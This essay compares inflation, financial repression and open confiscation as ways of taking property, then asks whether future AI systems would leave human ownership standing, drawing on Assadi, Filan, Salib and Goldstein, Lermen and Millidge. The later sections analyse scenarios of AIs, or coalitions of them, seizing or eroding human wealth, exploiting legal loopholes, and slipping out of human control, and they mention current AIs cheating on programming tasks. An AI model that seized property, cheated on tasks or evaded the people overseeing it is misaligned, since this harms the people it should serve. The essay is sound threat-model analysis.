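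Most Americans were aware of recent inflation. For *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?*, Stantcheva (2024) surveyed two samples of Americans, of 1,500 and 504 people, around the end of 2023. In the larger sample, 92% knew prices had risen over the past year, and the median estimate was 5%, above the true rate of 3.4%. About 73% said their purchasing power had fallen.

Fewer people, only 46%, said inflation had reduced the value of their savings. About 39% thought it had increased the real value of their debts, when it actually reduces it, though the question explained that real value meant the amount owed relative to the general cost of living. People learn about inflation mostly from their own shopping, Stantcheva found, but shop prices don't show them how much value their bank balance has lost.

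Slow financial repression is much easier to miss than a burst of inflation, because no single price rise is alarming. American savers in the 1950s and 1960s had less to notice than German savers in 1923, who could see their money lose value within a day.

### Finding someone to blame

Even when owners notice a loss, they may blame the wrong people. Keynes accused European governments of directing public anger at "profiteers", business owners who grew rich almost automatically as the goods they held rose in price. He thought they were a consequence of inflation, not its cause.

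Something similar happened in America a century later, though it worked less well for the government. When Stantcheva asked people whom they felt angry at after seeing higher prices, 37% named the government, another 9% named President Biden, and 12% named businesses. Party loyalty influenced the answers, with 45% of Republicans angry at the government compared with 25% of Democrats. When she asked what causes high inflation, only 13% of high-income respondents and 3% of low-income ones mentioned monetary policy.

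People blame governments for inflation, but usually because it raises prices, not because it shrinks the public debt at savers' expense. A voter angry about the price of eggs may accept help with grocery bills as a remedy, but that help doesn't compensate bondholders for their losses.

People also judge an open cut more harshly than an equal loss through inflation. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people in Canada about two struggling employers. When one cut wages by 7% with no inflation, 62% called it unfair, but when the other raised wages by 5% with inflation at 12%, only 22% did. Workers lost between 6% and 7% of their purchasing power in both cases. The question was about wages, but the result is some of the clearest evidence that people resent erosion less even when they are told the inflation rate.

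Resentment of inflation can still bring down a government. In 2024, governing parties lost votes in all ten developed countries whose elections John Burn-Murdoch examined for the *Financial Times*, the first time this had happened in almost 120 years of records. Voters had other complaints, such as immigration, so inflation can't explain all of the losses.

In *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes* (2024), Federle, Mohr and Schularick studied 365 elections in 18 rich countries since 1948 and found that ten percentage points of unexpected inflation raised the vote for extremist and populist parties by about 15%. The effect was larger when wages fell behind prices, which suggests that voters react more to shrinking wages than to shrinking savings. A government could probably erode savings for a long time if wages kept growing, as they did in most rich countries for decades after the Second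 World War.

### Spreading the loss and collecting it

A government that wants 10 billion can take 1,000 from each of 10 million savers or 100 million from each of 100 landowners. No saver would hire a lawyer over 1,000, while a landowner might pay for a newspaper campaign or a coup. But the savers have 10 million votes and the landowners have 100. Spreading a loss widely therefore protects a government better against lawsuits and coups than against elections.

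Inflation is also cheap to collect. If the public holds 100 billion in banknotes and the government prints and spends another 25 billion, prices may rise by about 25%. The new notes then buy what 20 billion bought before, and the old notes have lost the same 20 billion in purchasing power. The government doesn't have to value anyone's property or send anyone a bill. A ceiling on deposit interest rates is nearly as simple, because the banks apply it to every account. Confiscating a factory is harder, since the state has to find it, take it from its owner and run it.

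Inflation is an easy way to raise revenue only while people keep holding the money. Once they expect high inflation, they spend their notes quickly or switch to foreign currency, so the government has to print faster to get the same real income. Between December 1920 and August 1923, the quantity of paper marks in circulation in Germany grew more than 1,400-fold, but their total value fell from 4.8 billion gold marks to about 0.1 billion. By then the government had little value left to take from people holding marks, and inflation was wrecking its ordinary tax system because taxes lost most of their value before they reached the treasury.

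A controlling shareholder has even less work to do. A share issue needs a few documents, and the company usually pays for the lawyers.

### Promises that are best to break later

The claim about future investors is harder to assess because of time inconsistency. A promise is time-inconsistent if the best choice is to make it now and break it later. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-meaning government can face this problem. To encourage people to build factories, it promises not to seize the factories or tax them heavily. But once the factories exist, their owners can't unbuild them, and the government is tempted to take more than it promised.

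Inflation creates the same temptation. Suppose a government borrows 100 billion for a year and promises 2% inflation. Lenders want a real return of 2%, so they accept an interest rate of about 4%. If inflation is 2%, the government repays about 102 billion in today's money, but if it lets inflation reach 7%, it repays only about 97 billion.

Lenders who expect this will demand a little over 9% interest. The government then gains nothing from 7% inflation, because it again repays the equivalent of 102 billion. But if it keeps its promise of 2%, it repays 107 billion, 5 billion more than if lenders had trusted it. A government that lenders distrust therefore ends up with either high inflation or expensive debt, whatever it intends to do.

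Erosion therefore damages reputations, just as seizure does. Its one real advantage is that lenders find it harder to interpret. Everyone can date a seizure, whereas 7% inflation may come from an oil shock, a mistake or a plan to shrink the debt. Lenders who cannot tell these causes apart will probably lose some trust, but not all of it.

That advantage disappears when erosion is repeated. Argentina eroded its domestic debt until it depended largely on foreign loans, which it could not inflate away. Erosion also makes it harder for controllers to raise money. Before Bulgaria's 2002 reform, investors valued companies so low that a controller who wanted to raise money honestly would have received very little for new shares.

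Financial repression can avoid the problem for longer, because it works even on savers who expect to lose.

### How often governments have done each

If governments find it easier to inflate a debt away than to default on it openly, they should default less often on debts in their own currency. *The Forgotten History of Domestic Debt* (2008), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, counts about 70 open defaults on domestic debt since 1800 and about 250 on debt owed abroad, although domestic debt made up almost two-thirds of public debt in the 64 countries with long records. These defaults include missed payments, forced exchanges into worse bonds, and the American cancellation of gold clauses in 1933.

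Inflation was much more widespread. Nearly every country Reinhart and Rogoff studied in *This Time Is Different* (2009) had gone through at least one inflation crisis, which they defined as a year with inflation of 20% or more.

This pattern fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Historians have recorded foreign defaults more carefully than domestic ones, because foreign creditors complained to their own governments and newspapers. Domestic lenders can also vote, which gives governments a separate reason to pay them. And governments were not trying to reduce their debt in every year of high inflation.

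Governments sometimes used both inflation and open default. Reinhart and Rogoff found that inflation averaged about 170% in the year of a domestic default, compared with 33% in the year of a foreign one. Many governments seem to have defaulted openly at home only when inflation was already out of control and could bring them little further benefit.

### Russia, Peru and Cyprus

The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in November 1917, confiscated property openly. Within a day they abolished private ownership of large estates without compensation. In December they nationalised the banks and ordered owners of safe-deposit boxes to open them so that officials could take any gold coins and bars. In February 1918 they cancelled the old government's debts, and in June they nationalised large industry.

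Several of the supposed advantages of erosion meant little to the Bolsheviks. They wanted to destroy landowners and capitalists as a class, so an invisible loss that left the owners in charge would have defeated the purpose. They could not be sure their government would last the year, and many expected revolution abroad to remove the foreign creditors too. On paper, they did protect some small savers by letting people of modest means exchange up to 10,000 roubles of old domestic bonds for a new Soviet loan.

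The Bolsheviks confiscated land and gold, which inflation could not devalue, but they also used inflation to erode the claims of people who held their currency. By the Soviet government's own estimate, printing money brought it resources worth 525 million gold roubles in 1918. This fell to 143 million in 1921 as the economy collapsed and people avoided holding cash.

Land reform is the most common way governments have openly taken property in modern history. The political scientist Michael Albertus collected data from around the world since 1900 for *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) and found that dictatorships redistributed land more often than democracies. This is surprising if redistribution comes mainly from poor voters' demands. Albertus argues that rulers redistribute land when they do not depend on landowners for support and no court or parliament can stop them. Taking the land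 also removes a group that might otherwise help overthrow them.

A military government that took power in Peru in 1968 began breaking up the great estates the next year. It paid the owners largely in long-term bonds that promised fixed sums, and inflation then made the bonds nearly worthless. When Peru introduced a new currency in 1991, one new sol replaced a billion old soles, so a bond for a million old soles was worth a thousandth of a new sol. In 2001 Peru's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the state could not settle the bonds at face value, but many holders were still waiting for payment more than a decade later.

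The state first replaced the Peruvian owners' real claims with nominal ones, and inflation then made those worthless. An observer in 1970 might have called this a forced sale, but by 1991 it was hard to distinguish from confiscation.

An open proposal to take money from ordinary savers can fail politically, as it did in Cyprus in March 2013. As a condition of a rescue by other euro countries and the IMF, the government planned to take 6.75% of every bank deposit up to €100,000 and 9.9% of anything above that. Crowds protested outside parliament, where 36 members voted against the plan, 19 abstained and none voted for it.

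The 6.75% that Cyprus sought from depositors was not large compared with what savers can lose to inflation. A deposit that pays 2% a year while prices rise by 4% a year loses that share of its purchasing power in less than four years. But Cyprus used the euro and could not create inflation on its own, so the government had to ask for the money directly.

The plan that replaced the levy spared deposits up to €100,000. At the Bank of Cyprus, the authorities converted 47.5% of larger deposits into shares, and at Laiki, the country's second-largest bank, large depositors lost nearly everything above €100,000. Many of them were foreigners who could not vote in Cyprus. Large depositors lost far more than they would have under the original levy, though they might have lost as much or more if the two banks had been liquidated.

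### Which conditions favour each method

The cases suggest five conditions that influence the choice:

| Condition | Favours erosion | Favours confiscation |
|---|---|---|
| The taker's time horizon | Expects to stay in control for decades | May soon lose control |
| Need for future investors | Must keep borrowing or selling shares | Has no further use for them |
| Concentration of wealth | Many small owners | A few large owners |
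| Owners' power to resist | Could block a seizure | Already defeated, or too weak to fight |
| Form of the wealth | Money or shares that the taker can issue | Land, gold or foreign currency |

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that how much a ruler takes depends on how long he expects to stay in power. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who stays to rule it takes less because he wants the villagers to produce something next year. A ruler who expects to be overthrown soon will behave like the passing bandit.

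Suppose seizing all of the owners' wealth would bring in 60, while eroding it would bring in 4 a year. After 15 years, erosion would have brought in more. If the taker could invest the 60 at 5%, erosion would need about 28 years to catch up, and at 7% it never would. A long time horizon therefore protects owners from seizure only if the taker values future income highly enough, and some secure rulers could earn more by seizing the wealth and investing it.

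When a government or controller no longer needs investors, that can outweigh every other reason to erode claims instead of confiscating them. A government with large oil revenues, or an AI system that could build and run its own factories, would lose much less by frightening savers. It might still prefer erosion for other reasons, such as avoiding resistance, but no longer to protect its reputation.

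Owners' power to resist has the most ambiguous effect of the five. Strong owners can deter an open seizure, as Cypriot voters did. But if they are a threat to the ruler, their strength is also a reason to take everything at once, before they can organise. The landowners Albertus studied lost their estates partly because they had been powerful. Concentrated ownership can also work either way, since a few very rich owners are an easy target for a popular government but may be able to bribe its ministers.

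The form of the wealth probably matters most, because it determines which methods are available. A state can erode a bond in its own currency by doing nothing while prices rise. It cannot inflate away the value of land, but it can hold down rents or force the owner to accept bonds in exchange for the land. A controlling shareholder who struck other people's names off the share register would plainly be stealing, so the controller has to reduce the value of each share instead.

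Blocking one method of taking property does not remove the motive. Bulgarian controllers may have turned to their companies' ordinary income once the law stopped them from issuing themselves cheap shares. After Cyprus joined the euro, its government could no longer inflate away deposits, but savers were still exposed because the government still needed the money.

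## Whether AI systems would leave human ownership standing

Rulers who took property in the past had a reason for restraint because they still needed most of the population to work. That reason would disappear if AI systems did nearly all the work. Almost everyone would then be a passive owner, living on rent, dividends and interest. AI systems might be able to take this property, and they would not need its owners for anything.

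Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would have good reason to leave human ownership alone if the law let them own property too. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He means future systems whose goals persist from one task to the next. Under his proposal, these systems could refuse work, earn wages and buy land, shares and bonds. People could no longer own the AIs, but they could own everything else, including the companies that build AIs.

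In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Assadi and the host, Daniel Filan, imagined reaching this point around 2100, after people and AIs had worked together for decades under the same property laws.

### The fear of being next

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't take Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win a war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they build also build less, so the winners would find less to buy.

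His main historical example is Bolshevik Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government tried to abolish money as well as private property. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

AIs would have a similar worry, because newer systems would eventually make them obsolete. An AI that had saved for years and could no longer find work would be in the same position as a human living on rental income. If AIs had already established that owners who produce nothing can lose everything, that AI would have no defence against losing its savings.

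A rough calculation shows that the fear need not be large. Suppose AIs own 90% of all wealth, people own 10%, and owners discount future income at 5% a year. Taking everything from people would raise the AIs' wealth by about 11%. But suppose the seizure also left every remaining owner with a 1% chance each year of losing everything. A steady income of 1 a year would then be worth 1 / 0.06 instead of 1 / 0.05, a fall of about 17%, and the AIs would end up about 7% poorer than before. For AIs as a group, seizure stops paying once the added yearly risk exceeds:

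break-even risk = r × h / (1 − h)

Here r is the discount rate and h is the human share of wealth. The break-even risk is about 0.56% a year if people own 10% of wealth, and 0.05% if they own 1%. Seizing people's property is therefore less tempting once their share has shrunk.

The calculation is less reassuring if only some of the AIs carry out the seizure. A coalition that owns 9% of all wealth and keeps the whole human 10% for itself would end up about 76% richer, even after the same fall in asset values. The other AIs would bear most of the cost, so the precedent protects people only if those AIs would act to stop the seizure.

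### Filan's objections

Filan suggested that AIs could deny property rights only to those who produce nothing. These rights are useful because they encourage productive people to cooperate and invest, and Alaskans are productive. AIs could end them for humans without threatening any system that still did useful work.

Assadi replied that this rule would threaten any AI that expected to stop working one day. His answer depends on continued progress. If engineers could upgrade old AIs indefinitely, or if AI design reached a limit, the best systems might never expect to become useless. Assadi thinks changing tastes and business methods could still make them obsolete, and that people might be upgradable too, but neither possibility is much to rely on.

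Filan then imagined an economy in which AIs that will never become obsolete do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and people do none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to an attack on human property by striking or demanding higher wages, which could leave the strong ones worse off. Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could instead seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that simple, repetitive jobs would still call for small, cheap systems. Nobody knows enough about future hardware to say how well the weaker AIs' threat would work.

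People who expect AIs to become far more powerful than humans could already set a precedent of this kind by not eating animals, as an example of how the strong should treat the weak. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general population, but that most still eat meat. Assadi replied that animals do not respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never thought about future AIs. The second point can't explain the behaviour of people who think about future AIs for a living. One person's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that a distant precedent may have little influence on people's choices.

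Filan also worried that one breach would invite others. He supposed that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of taking some human property. If 100 such AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would take property would be about 39% (1 − 0.995^100). Once one had done so, the rest would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

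### Assadi's concession

Assadi's argument is mainly about total expropriation. When Filan asked whether taking only part of a weaker group's property was also irrational, Assadi said not necessarily.

Assadi gave the example of two American policies towards Native Americans. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, and to sell most of the rest, partly under coercion. Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and other tribes and removed them from their land. Assadi thinks Jackson's policy was a mistake even for the United States, because tribes further west stopped trusting American offers and the wars with them became more costly. He called Jefferson's plan unjust but economically rational, because the stronger side could take most of the land and still have partners to negotiate with.

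Assadi also expects AIs to end up with most property whether or not people grant them rights, because they will earn more than people and invest the money. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that without them. These are personal guesses, and they do not cover a future in which people survive but lose most of their savings.

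### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property, but they rely on the gains from trade. They start from a world in which AIs have no rights and each side must decide whether to attack the other. In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first:

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
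| **AIs leave people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma because each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they could trust each other.

Salib and Goldstein propose that people and AIs make ordinary contracts with each other. People might give an AI computing power, for example, in return for a cancer treatment. Each exchange leaves both sides a little better off, and a war would end all future exchanges. Over many years, continued trade could be worth more than anything an attack would bring. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not deter an attack, because the victim could not sue afterwards.

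This works only while people have something to sell. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The authors replied that a key question was whether people would keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something.

People can keep a comparative advantage even if AIs are better at everything. Suppose an AI could earn 1,000 an hour designing medicines, or use the hour to inspect ten buildings. Each inspection costs it 100 in lost earnings, so it would gain by hiring a person who charges 80 per inspection, even if that person takes all day. But if another copy of the AI costs only 20 an hour to run, it could do each inspection for 2, and nobody could live on matching that price. People could keep living on their comparative advantage only if computing power stayed scarce enough to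 make every copy expensive.

Trade gives much less protection to people who live entirely on property income than to skilled workers. An AI that mistreats a skilled worker may lose the work, but if it seizes a field, it still has the field and no longer pays rent.

Salib and Goldstein's analysis of weaker rights suggests a further problem. They consider a law that stops people from deleting AIs but still lets owners make AIs work for them. Such a law is a transfer, because whatever the AIs gain, people lose. With the payoffs above, people could give up 1,500 of the 5,000 they get from an unopposed attack. They would keep 3,500, more than they get by leaving AIs alone, and the AIs would get 1,500, more than they get by fighting. But if an unopposed attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer would satisfy both sides. The AIs would need more than 1,000, which would leave people with less than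 the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone.

Salib and Goldstein add that AIs would have little reason to believe such a promise, because people would always be better off breaking it. People would have the same reason to doubt a promise from AIs. Rent paid to people who contribute nothing new is a transfer from AIs, and AIs would be more tempted to stop paying it as they became stronger. Assadi's argument is meant for this situation, since it does not require people to be useful, but it cannot rely on gains from trade.

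### AIs as taxpayers

The podcast host Patel compares people in such an economy to retirees. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income gives up roughly 20% of it to support old people, most of them strangers. Workers pay because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse, though they might well leave if the rate were 99%. AIs could similarly put up with human owners and modest taxes if the legal system gave them enough in return. Patel adds that people start with nearly all the factories, chips and capital, so AIs that worked within human law would grow faster than any that tried to build their own economy.

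A published reply to Patel argues that groups seldom keep political power after losing economic power, and gives the European aristocracy as an example. Modern states have always needed human workers, and workers could use that need to win concessions. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to people.

American retirees also have protections that human owners might lack. They vote, and most workers have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. AIs might expect to retire too, if Assadi is right about obsolescence, but they would have no human parents to support.

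Even retirees who can vote are more likely to have their pension formula changed than their pensions cancelled. British pensions linked to the Retail Prices Index will still be paid after 2030, but they will grow more slowly. A government of AI taxpayers could likewise keep every human pension and change the formula so that payments grow more slowly.

### Whether titles can survive without power

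In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen argues that today's shares will not entitle anyone to a large part of a future run by superintelligent AI. Property rights, he argues, are records that somebody has to enforce, and they last only as long as the enforcer has more power than anyone who wants to ignore them. He thinks the head of an AI company who had secretly made a superintelligent AI loyal to himself would not step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss him, and that an AI with its own goals would care even less about the board's documents.

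Lermen accepts that many AIs might recognise one another's property, much as countries keep treaties to avoid war. But the AIs could leave people out of the agreement. A perfectly benevolent AI might not preserve the current distribution of wealth either, since it would have no reason to consider it fair.

The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting under Lermen's post, argued that property could survive, though he called this only one of many possible outcomes. He thinks AIs may continue to follow their developers' written specifications, and that secretly changing those would require help from many employees. The business leaders and officials who controlled the AIs would mostly be rich, with a stake in the existing order and little time to design another. Money could therefore keep its value.

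Other readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that current AIs already cheat on programming tasks, so they do not reliably follow their specifications. Another thought a committee in charge of the AIs would become a new ruling class and ordinary shareholders would no longer matter. A third put the chance that a superintelligence would ignore human property rights above 90%, but thought the people controlling an obedient one might use shareholdings as a convenient way to divide what they had won.

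A better reply to the idea of an AI-only agreement is that, after decades of shared business, people's claims and AIs' claims would be hard to separate. An AI might own bonds in a company that belongs partly to human pension funds, secured on land that the company leases from a family. Cancelling every human title would force courts to decide what happened to the lease, the bonds and the AI's money. AIs could sort this out if they stood to gain enough, but having to do so would make seizure harder.

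That protection takes time to build, so the dispute depends heavily on the speed of change. Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses the rest of the world economy, because it would need nobody else's cooperation. The risk depends partly on whether each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. If it does, AIs that improve their own software could set off an explosion of accelerating progress. Around the start of 2026, Assadi thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that research had met this condition in recent years. But he put the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%, because he thought the supply of chips could not grow fast enough to keep up. Someone who considers an explosion likely should find Lermen more persuasive.

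Enforcement would matter even in a gradual transition. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers settlements in distant galaxies, where neighbours might not learn of a conquest for millions of years, and proposes AI enforcers that travel with the settlers. Human owners would then depend on whoever wrote the enforcers' instructions, as they would on Earth if AIs ran the courts, the police and the land registry.

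### Measures that apply to everyone

Suppose Assadi is right that AIs would never dare to strip humans of their titles to property, for fear of setting a precedent that a group can lose everything because of who its members are or because they have stopped being useful. Inflation, a low ceiling on deposit rates and a tax on all idle land don't set that precedent, because they apply to every owner, human or AI. Governments have used these measures for centuries without abolishing property.

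Unexpected inflation can hurt people far more than AIs. Suppose an AI has 10 in ten-year bonds and expects future wages worth 100, which will rise with prices. Five points of unexpected inflation a year would reduce the bonds' real value by 39%, so the AI would lose 3.9, or about 3.5% of its total wealth. A retired person with 110 in the same bonds would lose 39% of their wealth. If the AI had also borrowed 10 at a fixed rate for ten years, its gain as a borrower would cancel its loss on the bonds.

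Lermen describes another method. He expects a far more capable AI to find ways of getting people to sign away their property in legally binding contracts. Other AIs would have little to fear from that precedent if they could understand the contracts.

Assadi could reply that weaker and older AIs would hold many of the same claims as people, and would resist measures that eroded those claims. This is most plausible if AI progress creates successive generations of retired systems with large savings. They might own far more bonds and land than people do, and they would probably notice a loss much sooner than human savers. Working AIs might support them, because they would expect to live on similar savings later.

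But shared ownership did not protect the holders of government debt after the Second World War. Governments in many rich countries kept real interest rates below zero for years at a time, even though many bondholders could vote and some had influence. Retired AIs could also be passive owners with little power, since they would have no work to withhold in a strike. AIs still at work would have time to move their savings into assets that a measure like this did not affect, so they might protect themselves instead of opposing it on everyone's behalf.

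If AIs and people used the same bank accounts, the AIs' ability to move their money elsewhere could keep interest rates up for everyone, just as human depositors who can switch banks protect those who never do. If they held the same class of shares, AI shareholders could challenge a sale of new shares to insiders at a low price, and human shareholders would benefit without doing anything. This protection depends on people and AIs holding the same claims on the same terms. A bank that paid higher rates only to customers who compared rates every hour could keep its AI depositors without paying most people any more.

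## How human claims could lose value in an AI-run economy

People could keep all their property and still end up owning only a small share of the economy. Beren Millidge expects this to happen peacefully, over many decades or even centuries. He compares people in that future to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics but lost their dominance to industrialists, many of whom had started with very little.

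Millidge assumes that some AIs will act on their own behalf and be able to earn, save and invest. If AIs can't own anything, any share one person loses goes to another person, and his argument becomes one about inequality among people.

### Millidge's comparison with the aristocracy

Aristocrats held most of their wealth in farmland, while the fastest growth was in factories, mines and railways. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps computing power or the AI systems themselves. People who own today's houses and companies would have to move their money into the new assets before it was obvious which ones mattered.

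Savers could avoid guessing which investments will do well by owning a little of everything, but they can't buy into a new company until it sells shares, as in today's stock markets. It may not need to sell many shares. Some industrialists, for example, borrowed enough to build one factory and paid for the next out of the first one's profits.

Existing owners could keep their share of the economy if they charged newcomers enough for land, money or machines. Millidge thinks they would charge too little because they wouldn't know what the newcomers could afford. Every landlord in a district might know that a field yields 100 a year and that a farming family needs 60 to live. With many families looking for land, the rent rises to about 40 and the family saves nothing. But an industrialist might want the field for a factory that will earn 1,000. The landlords don't know how much it will earn,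 and they compete for his business, so he might pay 50 and keep 950 to invest. People renting out computing power to AIs could make the same mistake.

Millidge also expects shareholders to lose control of companies before they lose ownership. Managers already know far more about a company than most of its owners do, and AI managers would be faster and better at coordinating with each other.

### How quickly the human share could fall

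If human wealth grows by 25% a year after inflation and total wealth grows by 30%, the human share halves in just under 18 years. In that time, human wealth grows about 52-fold and total wealth about 103-fold. People would have far more purchasing power, as Millidge expects, and would have lost only relative to the constant-share baseline.

A gap of that size would appear if newcomers received one-sixth of each year's new wealth and everyone who already owned something divided the rest in proportion. If "leak" is the newcomers' fraction, the human share is multiplied each year by:

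yearly factor = (1 + (1 − leak) × growth) / (1 + growth)

The time it takes for the human share to halve depends heavily on both numbers:

| Newcomers' fraction of new wealth | Economy grows 3% a year | Economy grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,400 years | 300 years |
| One-sixth | 142 years | 18 years |
| One-half | 47 years | 6 years |

Millidge is right that even a 1% leak would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing, but that would take centuries. His argument depends on a much larger leak. He believes existing owners already receive less than half of new value, but gives no measurement. He also leaves taxes out of the calculation, and they could return some of the newcomers' gains to people.

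*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds a similar drift when the newcomer is a foreign owner. The owner collects an untaxed rent from an automated economy and reinvests it in local companies, eventually holding almost 70% of the country's capital. If the rent grows to nearly half of output, the government also comes close to insolvency. Taxes and other policies prevent this near-insolvency and keep foreign ownership below 60%, though it may still exceed half.

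Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that it makes no difference to a country's people whether foreigners or autonomous AIs receive the income, so the simulation is relevant to ownership by AIs. In either case, the damage comes mostly from reinvestment, because an outsider who spent the income on local goods would not own more of the country each year.

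### What happened to British landed fortunes

Many noble families are still rich, which seems to count against Millidge's comparison. In *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018*, Bond and Morton (2023) looked up the probate records of hereditary peers, which show the value of what a person left at death. They found records for 3,074 of the 4,014 peers who died between 1858 and 2018, and the average estate was worth about £11.9 million in 2018 money.

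The price of farmland, the peers' main asset, fell by almost two-thirds in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet their average wealth rose after inflation and kept pace with GDP per person. Some of the richest had begun moving money into company shares in the 1880s.

The serious decline came later, among peers who inherited their titles after about 1920. They left about £5 million in today's money, down from more than £20 million for those who had inherited before, according to an article by the same researchers in The Conversation. Britain doubled its top rate of inheritance tax to 40% in 1920 and later raised it to 80%. But other rich people's share of the country's wealth was also shrinking. The wealthiest 1% owned about 70% at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s, and the peers' fortunes fell roughly in step with theirs.

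Some of the recorded decline may not have been a real loss of wealth, because peers who expected high taxes had reason to give money away early or put it in trusts that don't appear in the records. According to Bond and Morton's earlier paper, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), the inflation-adjusted value of peers' estates had returned to Victorian levels by the end of the period, but their value relative to the rest of the economy had not.

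This supports Millidge's prediction that old owners can stay rich while their relative position declines. It supports his explanation less, because the largest losses came with high taxes and a general fall in top fortunes, long after factories had replaced farms as the main source of new wealth. If taxes were the main cause, the owners' political weakness hurt them more than their failure to invest in the right things.

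Earlier displacement is still possible, because the records begin in 1858, about a century after the Industrial Revolution started. Since the population was growing, a family that only kept pace with GDP per person was losing its share of total GDP. New peerages for wealthy businessmen also hid some of the decline among older families between the wars.

British peers were also unusually fortunate. They never faced a revolution like those that dispossessed many nobles in France and Russia, and for much of the period they had their own chamber of Parliament. Humanity might have less influence over an economy in which it did none of the work.

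### When land and energy become more expensive

A family whose wealth has grown 52-fold isn't poor unless the prices of the things it needs have risen even faster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich.

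AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Producers might also stop making resource-intensive goods for people, because selling to AIs would be more profitable. Entertainment and medical advice could become almost free while food and housing became unaffordable.

A family that spends a fifth of its income on basic needs can afford them until their price has risen five times as much as its income. If its income grew 52-fold, the price would have to rise about 260-fold before the family could no longer afford them. For someone on a fixed pension who spends the same share, a fivefold rise would be enough.

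A pension linked to inflation might not help much either. If food, housing and energy make up 20% of the official index, and their prices rise by half in a year while everything else becomes 20% cheaper, the index falls by 6%. A pensioner who spends 80% of a pension of 100 on those basic needs and the rest on other things now has 94 to pay for goods that cost 136. This could happen even if the index were compiled honestly, unlike Argentina's, because its weights would not match the pensioner's spending.

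This route assumes that AIs, or the people who own them, have enough money to bid against everyone else, that they want the same resources, and that supply can't keep up. The last assumption is the least certain. An economy that could grow by 30% a year would probably be good at building power stations, although it couldn't make more land where people live. Rising prices would benefit anyone who already owned land or shares in energy companies, so tenants and people with only money claims would be most at risk.

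### Taxes that passive owners can't pay

Landowners would gain from higher land prices only if the government let them keep the gain. A land tax charges a family and a data centre the same amount for the same plot, though only the data centre earns money from it.

If the rent a plot could earn stays constant, its price is roughly:

price = yearly rent × (1 − fraction taxed) / required return

If a family owns land that could earn 5,000 a year in rent, the land is worth 100,000 with no tax and a required return of 5%. Demand from data centres then raises the possible rent to 100,000 a year. If the government taxes half of that, the family owes 50,000 a year and may have to move, but it can sell the land for 1 million. If the tax takes 95%, the family owes 95,000 a year and can sell for only 100,000. That equals the land's original value, but invested at 5% it would cover the rent on only a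 twentieth of the plot.

A tax like this needn't treat people and AIs differently, and it hurts people only if the revenue doesn't come back to them. If the government divided the money equally among its citizens, anyone with less land than average would gain. The effect on people therefore depends mainly on whether they would still decide how the government spent the revenue.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares governments that depend on AI taxes with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which share enough of their oil money to give most citizens a fairly comfortable life. But those citizens have little say over how much they receive, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose control of their income than that governments would let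 them starve.

### Ownership too complex to check

People could also lose money because they no longer understood what they owned. Millidge notes that a pension fund may invest in new companies through a long chain of intermediaries, each of which takes a cut. If five of them each take 1% of the assets a year, after 30 years a saver has about 22% of what the investments would otherwise be worth (0.99^150). Every fee could be legal and written into a contract.

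*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that the most capable AI agents could find legal loopholes and exploit information that people and weaker agents lack. It cites early studies in which more capable agents got significantly better results in negotiations. Kulveit and colleagues write that financial markets might become too fast and complicated for people to regulate them or make informed decisions.

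Legally owning an income may then mean very little. In a discussion of the paper, Kulveit gave the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power through a subtle, gradual process. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to him.

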